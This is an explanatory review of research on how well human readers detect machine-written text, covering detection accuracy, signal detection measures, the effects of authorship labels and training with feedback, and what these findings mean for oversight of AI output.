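# Whether people can tell and care that text was machine-written, and what follows for oversight

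## The two questions and how they are measured

Large language models are computer programs that produce text on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used them to write emails, school essays, news copy, fiction and many other things. Researchers ask readers of this text whether a machine wrote it and what it is worth. A reader's answer to one question may well affect the answer to the other, but someone can be good at answering only one of them.

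Whether people can tell that text was machine-written and whether they care are separate questions, as a case of emailed apologies shows. In October 2025, two professors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign confronted dozens of students in an introductory data science course about faked attendance, and students began to apologize by email. Karle Flanagan, one of the professors, took the first email as a student owning up, Vigdor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *The New York Times*. A second and a third email followed with the same sincere apology, which then no longer seemed sincere. The professors concluded that AI had written the emails, though a columnist at the student newspaper, The Daily Illini (2025), was careful to describe this as their claim.

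A reader can ask who wrote the first email, whether the student, a model, or the two together. The reader can also ask how good it is as an apology, meaning whether it is clear, polite and fit for the occasion, and whether its claims are true, namely that the student cheated and is sorry. A student could type the whole email or let a model choose every word, and be sorry or not in either case. The later emails didn't change the text of the first. Flanagan learnt something about its authorship from them and then inferred something about its sincerity. The inference may have been sound, but it was an extra step. Quality and truth are both part of what a text is worth, but a reader can see polish on the page, while checking a fact usually means looking elsewhere.

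### Where authorship matters to oversight

Oversight of AI means people checking what AI systems produce, with the power to correct or reject it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the kinds of human involvement in AI systems, also requires that the overseer be prepared for the job and in a position to intervene, which excludes a person who rubber-stamps every output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes oversight as a deliberate, explicitly assigned activity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes among overseers operators who watch single outputs, subject experts who review borderline cases and developers who study a system's behaviour over time.

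Authorship matters to this work in two places. One is the evaluation of AI output. Evaluators are people who judge what a model has produced, whether to train it, to test it or to approve a particular text for use. Haverals and Martin note in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of models, has a category for creative writing. Language models now score and compare texts as well, and researchers call models in this role AI judges. Researchers have proposed splitting tasks that are too hard for one person to check whole into smaller pieces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these proposals assume a person can give a clear and correct judgement on each piece.

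The other place is disclosure to the public. The European Union's AI Act, for example, contains transparency obligations for AI-generated content. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-made art, observes that such rules are usually justified as a way to prevent deception. That justification holds only if readers cannot tell unaided that a text was machine-written and would want to know.

People may be able to oversee the machines that write text even if they cannot recognise the text as machine-written. An evaluator normally knows that a model produced the text and has to judge whether it is any good. Someone who cannot recognise machine prose may still catch a false statement that someone who always recognises it would miss.

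### Who counts as the author

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the user's request (the prompt) and the text so far. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. This procedure does not fix a single machine style. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detection, lists some factors that change the output: the model version, the prompt, the settings for the random choice, and any later revision.

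The person writing usually contributes something too. Schnell imagines one writer who drafts an essay and asks a model only to correct the grammar, another who uses a model's outline but writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, gets a draft from the model and then rewrites each paragraph. Sometimes the software offers help without being asked, as when the Illini columnist had typed "overr" and it suggested the rest of "overridden" in grey. A workable convention is to call a text machine-written when a language model produced most of its wording, and to call its authorship mixed when a person and a model both contributed wording or ideas. These categories overlap. For example, an apology that a model worded from a student's rough notes is both machine-written and of mixed authorship.

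Several researchers have therefore replaced the choice between human and machine with a scale, but they disagree about what it should measure. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) distinguish four stages of AI involvement, in which the model helps only before the writing starts, changes the form of a human draft, adds content, or expands a minimal instruction into a full post. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) also has four classes (human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully generated), but it separates low from high by whether the model restructured the text or only touched up its sentences. A student's email that a model reorganised without adding ideas would be in the "high" class on this second scale, but probably only at the second stage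 on the first. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to measure the editing word by word.

This matters to any experiment on detection, because someone has to decide which answers count as correct. In Schnell's notation, *Z* is the full history of how a document came about, and *X* is the finished text. The experimenter applies some rule *g* to the history to get a label, *Y* = *g*(*Z*), while the reader sees only *X* and tries to guess *Y*. Suppose a student drafts an apology and a model polishes it. A reader who answers "human" is right if the label depends on who wrote the first draft, but wrong if it depends on whether any machine-chosen words remain.

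### Turing's imitation game

The detection question is much older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too unclear to discuss, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room sends written questions to a man and a woman and tries to tell from their typewritten answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

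The same text can do well on one question and badly on the other. In one of the specimen exchanges in Turing's paper, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105621 instead of 105721. Turing later remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A slow, wrong answer therefore helps the player in this game, but an evaluator checking the sum would reject it.

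Most experiments on machine-written text give the reader a harder job than Turing's interrogator had, because the reader has only a finished text and cannot follow up a suspicious passage with another question. For this reason, Schnell describes detection as the game played backward. A professor who doubts a student's emailed apology can call the student in, but won't get new evidence by rereading the email.

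### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

Detection accuracy is the share of texts whose author, human or machine, a reader identifies correctly. It doesn't show how often the reader misses machine text or whether she favors one answer. Suppose a reader judges 100 machine-written and 100 human-written texts, and answers "machine" for 30 of the machine texts and 20 of the human ones. She is right about 30 machine texts and 80 human ones, or 110 of the 200, so her accuracy is 55%, slightly better than chance. But she missed 70 of the 100 machine texts and answered "human" three times out of four.

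Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems like hearing a faint tone, separates a reader's ability to tell machine text from human text from her tendency to answer "machine". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. In the case of authorship, each text gives the reader some impression of machine-likeness, which can be pictured as a point on a line. Machine-written texts fall further along the line on average than human-written ones, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a threshold, called the criterion, and answers "machine" whenever a text passes it. The hit rate *H* is the share of machine texts that pass. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of human texts that pass, and each of those is a false positive.

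Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between those averages. In the notation of *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, the formulas are:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative numbers. For the reader above, *z*(0.30) is about −0.52 and *z*(0.20) is about −0.84. Her *d′* is therefore about 0.32, where 0 would mean she could not separate the groups at all. Her *c* is about 0.68, and a positive value means she is reluctant to answer "machine". This bias is strong enough that even the average machine-written text falls short of her threshold.

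A second reader answers "machine" for 80 of the 100 machine texts and 70 of the human ones. He is also 55% accurate, and his *d′* is also 0.32, but his *c* is −0.68. As a teacher, he would wrongly suspect 70 of every 100 honest students, while the first reader would suspect 20. People with the same *d′* can also differ in accuracy. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes two people in a memory test, one 84% correct and the other 74%, who both have a *d′* of about 2.0. The lower scorer says "yes" too readily. Accuracy also changes with the mix of texts. Without reading any differently, the first reader would score 75% on a pile that was nine-tenths human-written and 35% on one that was nine-tenths machine-written.

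The formulas assume that both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread is doubtful and that yes-or-no answers cannot test it, though graded confidence ratings can. If a reader never calls a human text "machine", *z*(*F*) has no finite value, which is a problem when each person judges only a handful of texts. Wixted's remedy is to count half a false alarm instead of none. The term "sensitivity" can also mislead, because in medicine and in Schnell's essay it means the hit rate alone.

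Experimenters can avoid the threshold by showing a reader one human-written and one machine-written text and asking which is the machine's. A general tendency to answer "human" then can't affect the score, though the reader may still favour whichever text comes first. The task is also easier, so percentages from paired and single-text experiments are not directly comparable. Under the same assumptions, a reader with a *d′* of 0.32 would pick correctly in about 59% of pairs.

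A *d′* near zero does not show why the reader failed. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two explanations: the human and machine texts may be so alike that no observer could tell them apart, or they may differ in ways that this reader overlooks or misreads. To find out which, they train a statistical model on measurable features of the texts, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, and test whether it can tell the texts apart when people cannot. Training readers can help only if such differences exist.

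### What the labels isolate

Readers' judgments about authorship can be marked right or wrong once someone has defined what counts as machine-written. Judgments of quality usually can't, so researchers record how readers respond to a text. Joos and colleagues asked readers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed with statements such as that the author "seems honest and genuine". *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) measured how heavily researchers edited an abstract. Other studies ask readers to choose between two texts. In each case the experimenter also controls what readers learn about the author.

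Haverals and Martin gave readers pairs of passages telling the same small story in a given style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in translation, and the other by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Readers chose the passage that fitted the style better. In the blind condition they saw only the letters A and B. In the open-label condition they saw the correct names, and in the counterfactual condition they saw the names swapped. Each reader met only one condition, because anyone who saw the labels change would have guessed the experiment's purpose.

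In a hypothetical experiment, readers choose the machine's passage 50% of the time when blind, 40% under true labels and 60% under swapped ones. The blind result shows no overall preference between the passages themselves. The fall from 50% to 40% is the effect of telling readers the truth. Attribution bias is how much more often readers choose a text labelled human than the same text labelled AI, in this case 60 minus 40, or 20 points. Because it includes both the loss from an AI label and the gain from a human one, it will tend to be about double the fall from blind to open-label. Comparisons across experiments have to allow for this.

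Paired designs also cannot show whether a shift in choices means that readers penalized the machine label or favored the human one, because whenever one passage has the first label, the other has the second. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) avoids this problem by showing each reader a single short story with a human label, an AI label or no author line. But changing only the label cannot show whether human and machine stories themselves differ. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about pictures of faces. Its solution, which also applies to text, is to combine both actual sources with every label, including no label.

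| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Machine text and human text, both unlabelled | The text | The effect of AI having written it |
| One machine text, unlabelled and truthfully labelled | The information | The disclosure penalty, if the rating falls |
| One text, labelled human and labelled AI | The label | Attribution bias, when readers choose between texts |
| Machine text labelled AI and human text labelled human | Text and label together | A total that nobody can divide between the two |

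Joos and colleagues urge researchers to separate the effect of AI's involvement from the effect of disclosing it. Many public arguments conflate the two. If people rate a text lower after learning that a machine wrote it, the drop isn't evidence that the machine wrote it badly. High ratings from readers who don't know a text's origin also don't predict how readers will rate it when they are told.

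Readers can still suspect that a machine wrote a text when the label is withheld, and asking about their suspicions can affect their ratings. Joos and colleagues left AI out of their opening instructions and asked about authorship only after readers had rated every post. Even with that order, when readers dislike a text and also think a machine wrote it, the suspicion may have caused the dislike or the reverse. *Beauty Is Human* argues that only an experiment that manipulates one of the two can show which caused the other.

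## How often ordinary readers guess right

Most experiments on authorship use readers with no special practice, often people who do small paid tasks online and judge a handful of texts each. In some experiments these readers did no better than a coin flip. In others they did somewhat better, though in at least one case the headline accuracy doesn't show it. Researchers commonly sum up the results by saying that people are "at chance", which is true only of the first group of experiments.

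### GPT-3 and a few minutes of training

In the best-known early study, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether readers could tell human writing from text by two OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT, GPT-2 and its much larger successor GPT-3. The texts were local news, recipes and stories beginning "Once upon a time". For each kind, the researchers collected 50 human examples and had each model write 50. They cut every text at the end of the sentence that passed 100 words. The 780 readers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each judged five texts on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

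Readers shown a mix of human and GPT-2 texts identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3 the figure was 49.9%, and the fall was steepest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two times in three, although half the texts were machine-written. About half of their answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, much the same as with GPT-2. The published rates imply a *d′* of about 0.4 for GPT-2 and zero for GPT-3, so the GPT-3 result reflects a failure to tell the texts apart and isn't explained by the readers' lean towards "human".

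Clark and colleagues then gave each of 1,170 new readers one of three short trainings before the GPT-3 task. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 53% after three practice pairs, and 55% after three practice texts with the answers explained. Only the last gain was statistically significant, and only when all the texts were analyzed together. Readers trained with the explained examples correctly identified about 50% of the machine texts, compared with about 36% for untrained readers.

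Clark and colleagues deliberately limited training to three examples, which is very little, to suit cheap evaluations. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) concluded that people learn the task when training includes explicit feedback. Untrained readers in other experiments produced results similar to Clark's. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites accuracy of 50 to 52% in six experiments by Jakesch and colleagues on self-presentations such as dating profiles.

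### Poems that readers got backwards

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) found that readers did worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. In the first of their two experiments, described in a Nature Asia press release (*人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, 2024), 1,634 people each read ten poems and judged whether a person or AI had written each one. Five were by a famous poet, such as Emily Dickinson or T.S. Eliot, and five were by ChatGPT-3.5 in the same poet's style (Smithsonian Magazine). Readers were right 46.6% of the time (*Is This Book AI-Generated?*). They were more likely to call ChatGPT's poems human than the real poets' poems, and the five poems they thought least likely to be human were all by real poets.

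Readers who saw no difference between the human and machine poems would have scored about 50%, so a score reliably below that means these readers noticed a difference but linked it to the wrong author. (If they favoured neither answer overall, their *d′* was about −0.17.) Porter and Machery suggest that readers expected to prefer human poetry, found ChatGPT's poems easier to understand, and took liking a poem as a sign that a human wrote it.

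The second experiment asked another 696 people to rate poems on 14 characteristics, including beauty, rhythm and originality. One group was told that people had written the poems, another that AI had, and a third was told nothing about who wrote them. The third group rated ChatGPT's poems higher than the human poets'. The group told "AI" gave lower ratings than the group told "human" on 13 of the 14 characteristics, regardless of who had written the poems. The gap between these two groups may include a bonus for the human label as well as a penalty for the AI label.

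Porter and Machery's title calls the machine poems "indistinguishable" from human ones. Davis (2024), a computer scientist, objected in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that nearly all the machine poems use the same few forms. His rule is to attribute a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88% of the machine poems and about 88% of the human ones. Davis made the rule after seeing these poems, which inflates its score on them, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of English poetry.

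The choice of poems also mattered. Porter and Machery took the first five poems that ChatGPT produced for each poet, without picking the best, while the human poems came from ten established poets whose work Davis calls "difficult and spiky". Two thirds of the readers were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they judged, though the more experienced readers did no better. One of ChatGPT's Chaucer poems was a passage from the real *Canterbury Tales*, so a reader who recognised Chaucer and answered "human" was marked wrong.

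### News items and ten genres

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgements that 1,054 people made about news items. The machine-written items came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small models that anyone can download. Readers used separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine had written each item and whether it was legitimate or fake. On the authorship slider, the average ratings of human and machine items differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). No model was reliably easier to spot than another.

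Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell machine-written text from human writing. Their data support this only weakly, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgements split in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The published figures are also inconsistent, since a median of 12 items per person would mean more than 6,000 judgements from 1,054 people, which is more than the reported total.

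Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, which Loth and colleagues attribute to learning and then fatigue. Fatigue is plausible, though at most a quarter of the readers got past 22 items. Learning is more doubtful, because when nearly every item is machine-written, readers can become more accurate just by answering "machine" more often.

The result was different when people wrote half the texts and language models wrote the other half. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged 500 such texts in ten genres, and about 59% of the 7,943 judgements that passed quality checks were right. With that many judgements, luck is an unlikely explanation. The accuracy corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.46. Readers were slightly more likely to answer "human" than "machine". They did better on factual and structured genres, and some models' texts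 were easier to spot than others. Practice during the task improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2%, which fits the suspicion that the early gains in the news experiment were mostly a shift in bias.

### A review of thirty studies

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and early 2026 and concluded that people in general do not reliably beat chance. The studies gave 34 estimates of accuracy, 24 of them for text. Ramos calculated a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) for each estimate. The interval lay wholly above 50% for all three voice estimates and three of the seven image estimates, but for only two of the 24 text estimates.

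That count makes readers of text look worse than they were. Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of raters, as if each rater had made only one judgement. By that method, a study with 21 raters needs about 71% accuracy to count as better than chance, and 12 of the 21 studies on text had 21 raters or fewer. With two raters, even a perfect score isn't enough. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified machine-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet the review's interval for that study includes 50%. Treating every judgement as independent would make the intervals too narrow, since one reader's answers tend to be similar.

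The accuracy figures don't all measure the same thing. The lowest, 28%, is a hit rate, the share of machine translations that 20 language instructors recognised. Ramos's table of studies doesn't list which model wrote the text. It also doesn't list false alarms, so readers can't calculate sensitivity from it. The raters range from online shoppers to surgeons and poetry critics. For the studies on application statements, manuscripts and essays, Ramos gives an average of 58%, weighted by the number of raters. This is close to the figure for the ten genres and is probably a better summary of the review than "chance".

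### Models released in 2026

The models in most of these experiments are now old. Joos and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026, and Gemma 3, a small Google model. Both models rewrote six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, following four prompts. Each of 214 people judged one original and three rewritten posts. They were right in 49.1% of the 856 judgements, wrong in 37.7%, and answered "don't know" in the rest. Joos and colleagues describe this as near chance.

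Readers seem to have told the posts apart better than that percentage suggests. Excluding "don't know" answers, they answered "machine-written" in 276 of 551 judgments of rewritten posts and 48 of 192 judgments of originals. A hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 25% give a *d′* of about 0.68, with a clear bias towards "human" (*c* is about 0.34). Counting "don't know" as either answer leaves *d′* at 0.58 or more. Accuracy was low because three quarters of the posts were rewritten and readers tended to answer "human". On an even mix, the same readers would have scored about 63%. There were only six originals, so one or two that were obviously human could account for part of the gap between the two rates.

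Readers who gave a definite answer caught the newer, larger model more often, spotting 54.5% of Claude's posts and 45.3% of Gemma's. They flagged 44.6% of posts when the prompt asked the models not to sound like AI, compared with 38.7% when it simply asked them to refine the post.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a stronger result for German chat messages, each cut to its first 25 words. Psychology students wrote the human messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the others. In some cases, the models imitated a particular student and then revised after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. In a separate experiment, still being prepared for publication, people's ratings of these messages had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a random machine message was rated more machine-like than a random human one 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

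In at least one set of experiments, newer models were harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues showed 3,824 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. One answer was written by a human and the other by GPT-4 or, in later experiments, GPT-5. Readers asked to pick the machine's answer had a *d′* of 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5. Those asked to pick the human's answer had a *d′* of 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5. With GPT-5, people did much better when looking for the machine, even though identifying either answer also identifies the other.

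| Experiment | Models | What readers judged | Reported result | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | GPT-2 | Single texts, about 100 words | 57.9% right | 0.4 |
| Clark and colleagues | GPT-3 | Single texts, about 100 words | 49.9% right | 0 |
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT-3.5 | Ten short poems | 46.6% right | −0.2 |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | Several | Single texts in ten genres | About 59% right | 0.5 |
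| Joos and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 | Single posts, three in four rewritten | 49.1% right | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Pairs of answers | *d′* | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5 | Pairs of answers | *d′* | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Laubrock | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Single messages, 25 words | AUC 0.82 | 1.3 |

All values in the last column except Zhao's were converted from the published rates under the equal-spread assumption. The paired values may overstate readers' ability, because *d′* from a paired task is about 1.4 times too high unless researchers correct for the easier format.

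### Why the results differ so much

The kind of text probably affects readers' scores more than its length does. Readers did far better with 25 words of student chat than with 100 words of a recipe, so short texts don't explain the low scores. People writing recipes or LinkedIn posts already follow a formula that a model can copy, while students chatting with friends mostly don't. Cherry-picking by researchers doesn't explain the low scores either. Clark and colleagues replaced only stories that copied their examples, Porter and Machery took ChatGPT's first five poems, and Joos and colleagues used the first version that each model offered.

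Readers' expectations also affect how well they detect AI text. In one small study in Ramos's review, people chatted with a partner who might be a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that it might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. Joos and colleagues make a related point about their own readers, whom the experiment asked to consider authorship. People scrolling through a real feed usually have no such reminder, so they are probably worse at detecting AI text.

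Conversation may also help, because a reader can follow up a suspicion. In Lancaster University's *Turing text editions*, a 2026 pilot built around a fictional dating app, 17 of 18 people recognised an AI partner after they exchanged three questions each. But the half of the pilot in which people chat with people was unfinished, so the false-positive rate is unknown, and someone who suspected every partner would have scored 18 out of 18.

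The available answers affect the score too. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* describes a test in which raters could also answer that a text was a mixture of human and AI writing. They correctly identified only five of 30 purely human texts (17%), calling 12 mixtures and 13 AI. That score can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip, because the raters had more than two answers.

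Even the better results are too poor for a decision about one text. A teacher who was as accurate with essays as Joos's readers were with posts would suspect one honest student in four and miss half of the machine-written work. But human and machine-written texts do differ, and software can detect the difference. Zhao and colleagues' statistical model distinguished human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Some people can also tell the texts apart. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that the majority vote of five frequent ChatGPT users was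 wrong about one article in 300.

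## Which cues readers use and why practised readers do better

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tried to find out why most readers miss differences that software and a few people can detect. They collected personal profiles from Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance-hiring site Guru, and trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write similar ones. In their three main experiments, 4,000 people each judged 12 or 16 profiles of 30 to 90 words, half of them machine-written. Accuracy was close to chance, even among the half of dating-profile readers offered a $3 bonus for getting nine of 12 right.

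These readers were right only half the time, but they agreed with one another about which profiles looked machine-written slightly more often than chance. They must have shared some cues that have little to do with authorship.

### Cues that point the wrong way

When Jakesch and colleagues asked readers to explain a judgement, 40% of the answers mentioned content, such as details of family life, 28% mentioned grammar and 24% mentioned tone. People often don't know why they judged as they did, so the researchers also measured about 180 features of the profiles and had another 1,300 people mark which profiles seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. This let them compare the features that made readers suspect a machine with those that were more common in machine-written profiles.

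| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | More common in |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense, repetition | A machine | Machine-written profiles |
| Conversational words | A person | Human-written profiles |
| Grammatical errors | A machine | Human-written profiles |
| Long words, unusual word pairs | A machine | Human-written profiles |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | A person | Machine-written profiles |
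| "I" and "my", family, the past, greater length | A person | Neither |
| "You" and "your" | A machine | Neither |

Readers would have done better with fewer cues. A rule that called a profile machine-written whenever at least a third of the people marking it found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. That low figure also shows that these short profiles contained little evidence of how they were written. The features in the table only partly explain readers' answers, since a statistical model using them predicted 57.6% of the answers correctly, compared with about 54% for predicting "human" every time.

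Three further experiments tested whether the cues could be used to make machine-written profiles seem more human. The researchers generated many more profiles and kept those that a statistical model predicted readers would take for human. About 600 new readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. One of the selected freelancer profiles begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and says almost nothing about work. The same language models had written the less convincing profiles, so the improvement came from selecting the text, not from using a more capable model.

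### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues tested people on whole articles. They took 150 human-written articles of roughly 700 words from American publications such as *The New York Times* and *Smithsonian Magazine*, and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Readers saw the articles one at a time in sets of 60, judged whether a person or a machine had written each one, and explained their judgment. Nobody told them which answers were right.

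In the first set, where GPT-4o wrote the machine-written articles, four readers who had never used language models, or had not used them for writing, did little better than chance. They labelled 57% of the machine-written articles as machine-written, along with 52% of the human-written ones, which gives a *d′* of about 0.1. Five readers who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and 3% of the human-written ones, a *d′* of about 3.3. The two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.0 and 4.4 on a five-point scale.

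Russell and colleagues picked these five readers for their accuracy, although the paper's title suggests that frequent use is enough. One had stood out in a pilot. The researchers then recruited ten more people who wrote or edited professionally and often used language models, and tested them on five of the hardest articles. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those five then scored 90% or more on the full first set, so fewer than half of these experienced users qualified. The selection also inflates the five readers' scores on the first set, but it can't explain how well they did on the other 240 articles they read afterwards.

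The five readers each made between 12 and 64 mistakes across the 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong on only one, because they relied on different clues and so tended to make different mistakes. One noticed that the invented experts had the same few names (an Emily or a Sarah appears in 63% of GPT-4o's articles). Another looked for quotations that didn't sound like speech, and a third considered how specific the details were. A vote helps much less when readers share a wrong idea, as many of the profile readers did.

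The five experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew to look for words that the models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as lists of exactly three items and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The four inexperienced readers also paid attention to vocabulary and grammar, but they suspected any fancy word and thought that correct grammar pointed to a human author. The experienced readers had learnt that people make more grammatical errors than machines do. When they mistook human writing for machine writing, they still mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, since people use words like "crucial" too.

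### Nine languages, mostly in pairs

The 87.6% average in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* extends the finding beyond English. Its 19 annotators, all researchers or students who worked on language technology, judged nearly 9,000 examples of news, essays, encyclopedia entries, tweets and other writing, each in their native language. The study was designed to find the upper limit of human ability, so it left out ordinary readers.

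Most of the tests were easier than Russell's because the annotators usually saw two texts and knew that exactly one was human. If every test had used pairs, 87.6% would correspond to a *d′* of about 1.6, or about 79% accuracy on single texts. Only one person judged the texts in 16 of the 21 tests, so a high or low score may reflect that person's skill as much as the language or genre. Scores ranged from 100% on some Russian, Arabic and Italian news to about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia entries. The researchers suggest that tweets are too short to judge, and that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data includes so much of it.

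The annotators found human texts more concrete, with exact names, dates and figures, and more varied in length, structure and feeling. Machine-written texts often lacked regional, cultural or religious detail, and some switched to another language. They also had more bullet points and other formatting, but the researchers note that this may partly reflect how they collected the human texts, so a reader who relied on formatting might do worse on other texts.

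### Disguised texts

Both studies also tested texts that the researchers had tried to make harder to recognise. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, the researchers told the models which differences to remove, and annotators judged the new versions for 13 of the datasets. Average accuracy fell to 72.5%. If the texts were judged in pairs, that would halve *d′* to about 0.8. The new texts still lacked cultural detail and variety.

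Russell and colleagues found that the majority vote of five readers was right about every article in two sets, one paraphrased by a model and the other written to avoid the clues the readers had listed. Individual readers did worse on the second set, catching an average of 74% of the machine-written articles, compared with 93% in the first.

One reader accounts for most of that fall. They caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the disguised ones. They had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. Jakesch's readers had made the same mistake about contractions. The other readers mostly stayed accurate but were less confident, and 15% of the verdicts on the disguised set had the lowest confidence rating.

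### What the annotators preferred

Ten annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* also chose which texts they liked best, in Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They preferred the human text about half the time. For the kinds of text they had found harder to identify, they chose machine text at least two-thirds of the time. The study concludes that people favour human writing when they recognise it and otherwise tend to prefer machine text.

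The figures don't quite support the second half of that conclusion. Readers could choose one human text or either of two machine-written ones, from the original and the revised instructions, or they could reject all three. Someone picking a text at random would choose a machine-written one two times in three, so choosing the human text half the time shows some preference for human writing. The result for the harder texts may show no preference.

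Annotators may have favoured text they recognised as human because of a bias towards fellow humans, as the study suggests. But they also complained that machine-written essays were verbose and shallow and made abrupt transitions, which are reasons to dislike an essay as well as clues to its author. On emotional questions, however, three of four annotators preferred the machine's answers to human ones from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Some of the human answers were mean-spirited.

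### Whether feedback can teach the skill

The best evidence that people can learn to recognise machine-written text comes from *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. 254 native Czech speakers read 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o, and readers had to say which one a human wrote. Half the readers, chosen at random, learnt whether they were right after each pair, while the rest got their results only at the end.

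Nobody told either group of readers what to look for. Readers who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The feedback group's odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group didn't improve.

Feedback seems to have worked partly by weakening readers' tendency to assume that the easier passage was the human one. In fact, both groups found the machine's passage easier to read about 70% of the time. The assumption still affected the readers who got feedback, but much less. Porter and Machery had suspected a similar mistake in people who took ChatGPT's poems for human. A few of the readers without feedback were consistently wrong, as the readers of poems had been.

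The effect on overconfidence may matter more in practice. The two groups were equally confident on average. Readers without feedback did worst when they were surest, and their fully confident answers were right less than half the time. A teacher with the same tendency who accused students only when certain would be acting on her least accurate judgements. Readers with feedback were right far more often when fully confident. Within that group, though, the link between confidence and accuracy was too weak to rule out chance. Feedback clearly removed a harmful certainty, but it may not have made confidence a good guide to accuracy.

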